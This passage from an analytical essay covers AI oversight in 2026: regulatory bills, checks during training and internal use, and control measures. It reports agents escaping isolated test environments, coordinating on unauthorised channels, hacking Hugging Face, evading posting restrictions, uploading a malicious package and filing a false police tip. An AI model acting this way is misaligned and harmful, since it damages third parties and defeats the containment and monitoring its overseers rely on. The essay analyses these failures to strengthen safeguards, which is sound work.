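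When Kelsey blocked thalidomide, she too acted against a company's wishes and on incomplete evidence. But she was applying a public law, and the company knew what evidence she considered missing. In 2026 the government had some of the power of a drug regulator without the same duty to explain itself. Conner wants any restriction on a model to come with mandatory disclosure and court review, and possibly a way for Congress to overrule it. Those conditions would provide the accountability that the present arrangement lacks, though a court would need to rule quickly to help a company that has lost its main product.

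### Bills for mandatory testing

Congress could replace the informal system with a statute, and its members have drafted many. In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a House bill that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group complained that the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

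Proposals became stricter in September, when OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules, including independent assessment and evaluations that a model would have to pass before deployment (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). Dario Amodei of Anthropic had called in June for regulation that could block unsafe releases. Their support fits the earlier model of two competing companies, in which each does better if both have to test fully. But large companies may also find it easier than small ones to pay for compliance, so their support doesn't prove that a particular rule is good.

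Four days after OpenAI's request, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft bill under negotiation in the Senate. The draft would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but it would override state laws. In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published principles that included a federal role in testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

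By early December there were three serious bills on frontier AI: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act goes furthest by requiring approval before any advanced model is released, which Hashim and colleagues see as a formal version of what the administration already does. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive.

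The White House has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Auditors could influence a model's design if they start while it is still in training, but a week before release they can do little more than ask for a delay.

The same is true of the bills. A rule that a model must have approval before release would certainly affect release dates. To affect design as the 1962 law did, it would also have to specify early what evidence the regulator will demand from developers, such as logs that let an investigator reconstruct what an agent did, or a tested way of withdrawing the model. Specifying this evidence is harder for AI than for medicines because researchers still disagree about how to measure some of the dangers. A regulator could start with requirements that engineers already know how to test and add others later.

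Thousands of patients had taken thalidomide before any approval, so in 1962 Congress strengthened the final approval decision and also regulated what companies did with a drug while they were still studying it. An AI law that applied only at release would leave a similar gap. In September a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked senators to require independent evaluations and wrote that models needed more examination before companies deployed them "both internally and externally".

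## Is release too late a point for the check?

A check at release comes after months of training and testing, and often after staff have been using the model for their own work, so it can't prevent harm the model does before then. Doctors gave thalidomide to thousands of Americans while the FDA was still refusing to approve its sale. AI companies had comparable failures in 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during a test and Anthropic's models did the same in several of Anthropic's own tests.

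OpenAI has added checks before it continues a training run and before staff may use a new model. These come earlier than a check at release, but OpenAI introduced them after the incidents. There is no public example yet of one stopping work before something went wrong.

### What can go wrong before release

OpenAI gave several reasons for controlling research more strictly than public use, according to 日本時事新聞. A model in training has not finished the safety training and reviews required for release. Researchers may run it on a larger scale than they would for the public, as when OpenAI ran 10,000 agents on a single mathematical problem. Training also produces too many actions for anyone to look at each one.

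Once staff use a model in their daily work, it can affect the systems the company uses to build and run its models. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. A mistake there could damage the next model, or the monitoring meant to catch mistakes.

Some effects of using a model internally, before release, are permanent. During an internal evaluation, OpenAI told a long-running model to post its results only on the company's messaging service. OpenAI says the model spent an hour finding a way around its restrictions, then posted the results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The company quickly closed the post, but other people had already seen the method and used it. The method was only a faster way to train a small language model, but a leaked password would have been just as hard to take back.

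Suppose a developer trains a model for four months and then lets staff use it for two months before release. The chance of a serious incident is 1% in each month of training and 2% in each month of staff use. The chance of at least one incident before release is then 1 − 0.99⁴ × 0.98², or about 7.7%, and even a perfect check at release would not change that figure. A check before staff use that halved the monthly risk of staff use would reduce it to about 5.9%, with most of the remaining risk coming from training.

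A model can harm many more people once it is released, so a check at release is still necessary even if there are earlier ones. But that check doesn't cover a model that a company keeps for its own use.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could carry out cyberattacks. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. Staff had switched off some safeguards so that the tests would show the models' full abilities, and relied on an environment cut off from the internet to contain them. According to OpenAI's technical report, the models got out of that environment and broke into parts of the company's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face's systems. The research model was mainly responsible. The models were trying to solve the test problems, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

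The trouble had begun two months earlier. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) takes its dates from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference on 5 August. In May, agents in a training run began leaving messages for one another on an internal service, and on 26 May some of them used the service to reach the internet indirectly. On 11 June OpenAI started training another model, which could read the earlier messages. The service broke down on 4 July, 39 days after agents first reached the internet, and OpenAI began treating the matter as a security incident the next day.

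OpenAI found out that its models had attacked Hugging Face only when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials. Hugging Face had already noticed the attack and cancelled them because the attacker had used them.

OpenAI published its full report on 26 August, more than seven weeks after its security response began. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two METR staff members and a contractor for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, was published the same day. It described a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

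OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. It also concluded that the safeguards in its products would have flagged the activity as unsafe, but it had not applied them to these tests. It had focused its monitoring on staff use and major training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. Because the company already had a way to detect the problem, ignorance of the danger is a weaker excuse than it would be for a wholly new kind of failure.

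The reason the warnings had so little effect is less clear. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that the company's report contained almost none of the models' reasoning and none of its employees'. Without the employees' reasoning, an outsider can't tell whether staff saw the warnings and came to accept them, as NASA's engineers accepted damaged O-rings, or whether the warnings never reached anyone who understood them.

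### Tests that affected real people

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged this behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

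In October the company published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which reported more unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. The company considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one July case, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Detecting and reporting this took two months, which the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

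Meta also disclosed an incident of this kind, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In August the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also reported one, in which agents in a cyber evaluation took sustained action against real people, well outside their task. Staff had given the agents internet access so they would have a real attacker's tools. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest evaluations, restricted internet access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered the design of its tests. It resumed most of the work around the end of September.

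These incidents complicate the case for testing models earlier. To find out whether a model is dangerous, testers may remove its safeguards or give it realistic tools, and the test can then cause the harm it was meant to prevent. More testing during development will reduce risk only if the tests are monitored and someone can stop them.

### How OpenAI moved its checks

Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then decided case by case which work could resume. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while smaller runs produced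 more evidence about alignment.

For the most serious security alerts, OpenAI also expected staff to pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

After a model in training reached an outside chatbot on 20 September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October, while it investigated and added blocks in two independent layers. On 28 September, during that pause, it published its guidelines for safety cases in training. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, sets out the main requirements:

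- The team writes a safety case before starting or continuing a frontier run of reinforcement learning. It covers alignment training, containment and monitoring.
- A colleague writes a "dissent report" that looks for holes in the case and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
- Senior leaders review the case. They include a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run.
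- The run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.
- OpenAI keeps records of what agents do in training, evaluation and staff use, in a form that nobody can alter.

On paper, this gate is stronger than the one before release, where the chief executive can overrule the safety advisers, but that depends on whether the chief executive can overrule a veto here too. The dissent report is a sensible way to counter confirmation bias, but a colleague who has followed the project may share the team's optimism, as people did in the valve experiment. Someone new to the project would be a better choice.

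The guidelines also assign accountability in advance by making the senior leader in charge of a run directly responsible for the safety case and for the response to any incident. OpenAI considers this in performance reviews. The company was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them.

The November rules extended the checks across a model's life. A model has to pass a safety review, which covers the model and its safeguards, before it moves from research to staff use and again before release. The Safety Advisory Group may examine these decisions, and the board's safety committee oversees them. OpenAI can halt research models through a central control it calls the "Control Room", without relying on each researcher to have programmed a way to stop them. If the Control Room fails, the models' output stops.

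The September incident shows how much the wording of such rules matters. A person began checking within minutes of the alert, but the job ran for another two and a half hours. The table compares what each rule would require in a case like this.

| Rule | What stops the job | Effect in a case like September's |
|---|---|---|
| August | Staff can't show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false | Staff should stop it within 30 minutes of the alert |
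| 28 September | Nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time | The job continues, because someone responded quickly |
| November | Monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet | The job stops automatically on detection |

About a month after OpenAI announced the August limit, its staff missed it by roughly two hours, unless the company had given the alert a lower priority. The automatic pause in the September guidelines would not have helped, but the November rule would have, because it removes the human decision that took so long. The November rule is a good sign that OpenAI learned from the failure, though the failure also shows how far a published limit can be from what people do.

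### Late for one model, early for the next

OpenAI's new checks came late for the models it was training in the summer of 2026. Agents had already reached the internet, and the company had to rebuild its research systems while work was in progress. The same checks come early for a model that starts training under the November rules, because the monitoring, the records and the means of stopping it are in place before training begins.

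Some of these measures were planned in advance rather than prompted by accidents. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that company policies already set conditions for halting development and provided for tests during training. OpenAI's April 2025 framework required safeguards during development for models at the "Critical" level. In August 2026, OpenAI decided that Astra might have reached that level, so it extended monitoring to all of Astra's work with tools. The immediate halt to research work was a response to the break-in, and OpenAI cites both the break-in and Astra's abilities as reasons for the two-week pause.

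But the threshold had a serious gap. OpenAI says Astra was the first model it designated as "Critical", so the research model that broke into Hugging Face had not triggered the stricter rule. A check tied to a capability level can come too late if the company sets the level too high or underestimates the model. Reviewing every frontier run, as the September guidelines require, avoids that mistake.

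AISI reached a similar conclusion about timing in October. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it warned that progress had outpaced several of the practices used to oversee AI and that risks were "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself". It proposed to develop better practices with companies and said it was not seeking to mandate requirements.

Axios reported on 24 November, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and these stronger models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier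 models for internal use only.

These are insiders' views, so they don't establish how dangerous the models are. But if a company kept its strongest models in-house, a rule that applied only at release would cover its weaker products and miss the models its staff feared most. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow its releases.

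### The price of stopping earlier

OpenAI says its stronger security caused "great cost and delays" to frontier research. Monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power required, so a developer with enough for 120 units of model use without monitoring can run only 100 with it. eWeek expects customers to wait longer for new products. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Register that the company would not pass the monitoring cost directly to customers.

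Some of this results from adding oversight late. OpenAI had to interrupt existing projects, examine them one at a time and move many of them to more secure systems. A project that starts on those systems avoids the interruption and the move, though it still has to be monitored. A general pause can also delay research that would make models safer. OpenAI reduced this problem by moving its safety and alignment work first.

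The harder objection is that a company that stops alone may lose ground to rivals that continue, and OpenAI says its own pause set it back against competitors. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. He also wanted mandatory national rules but thought companies should begin without waiting for governments.

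OpenAI's proposal of 30 November roughly outlines how a shared standard might work. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models reached an agreed level of capability. OpenAI wants the first of these checks to focus on how well people can monitor a model. It suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other tests to help judge when a model has reached the agreed level.

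*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* points out that a perplexity score might show that a model needs closer examination, but reviewers would still have to judge separately whether people could monitor it well enough. An agreement would also have to specify who reviews the evidence and who can require a pause. If each company measured and reported its own results, a rival would have little reason to trust them. In the earlier model of two competing companies, cooperation fails when neither can see whether the other has tested.

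### Assessors inside the company

Outsiders can test a product as customers, but they usually can't test a model that only the company's staff use. Public bodies also have limited access. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were deployed. But the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models, so it depends on their goodwill.

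Lehane proposed requiring companies to notify an organisation promptly, in writing, if a model under development or evaluation breaks through that organisation's security and gains access to protected systems or confidential information. This would help victims respond, but only after the harm had started.

Embedded assessors could get involved sooner. According to OpenAI, the four groups it admitted in November work in a secure environment on its premises, under protocols that provide for discussions with employees and for cooling-off periods to limit conflicts of interest. An assessor there in May might have heard about the agents' message board from an engineer weeks before anything reached Hugging Face, while a test of the finished model might not have revealed it.

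The assessors still depend on the company for access, and they can't veto a run. They may also be unable to tell the public what they saw, as METR found when Anthropic redacted its assessment of AI's role in the company's research. Companies have legitimate secrets, so some redaction is unavoidable, but a regulator with legal access could at least read the full version and act on the findings.

Government could also do the assessing itself. Commenting on OpenAI's proposals for national rules, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) noted that they would require building an industry of private assessors from nothing. It thought a government-run system could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier laboratories. The claim about independence seems right, but speed would depend on hiring enough specialists. AISI's own incident also shows that government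 testers need the same strict controls as companies.

### Signs that the new checks bind

A check binds if it can stop people who want to continue. The best evidence that one can bind before release would be a training run that reviewers vetoed, or a model they kept from staff, before any incident had embarrassed the company. OpenAI's refusal to release GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't settle the question, because the company made that decision at release. Anthropic's postponement of its next model in November comes closer, because the company acted before training began. But no published rule required the delay, so it shows that Anthropic's leaders were willing to wait, without showing that a check could have forced them to.

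OpenAI could publish how many runs its leaders reviewed, how many they vetoed or sent back, and what teams changed after reading a dissent report. Its largest run would be a good case to explain, since the company said in August that it wanted more evidence of alignment before proceeding. If it wrote down beforehand what evidence would be enough, outsiders or embedded assessors could later compare that with the evidence it had when it resumed.

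The stopping system is easier to test. Assessors could secretly plant a forbidden action in a harmless training job and measure how long the job takes to stop, including the time people take to decide. By the earlier formula for clean tests, if the system caught 20 out of 20 planted violations, assessors could rule out a miss rate above about 14%. If it caught 60 out of 60, they could rule out a rate above about 5%. The planted violations would have to resemble real ones, and a model that recognised the drill might behave differently. Even so, a few dozen unannounced drills would have a fair chance of revealing another delay like the one in September, when the job kept running even though the alarm had worked.
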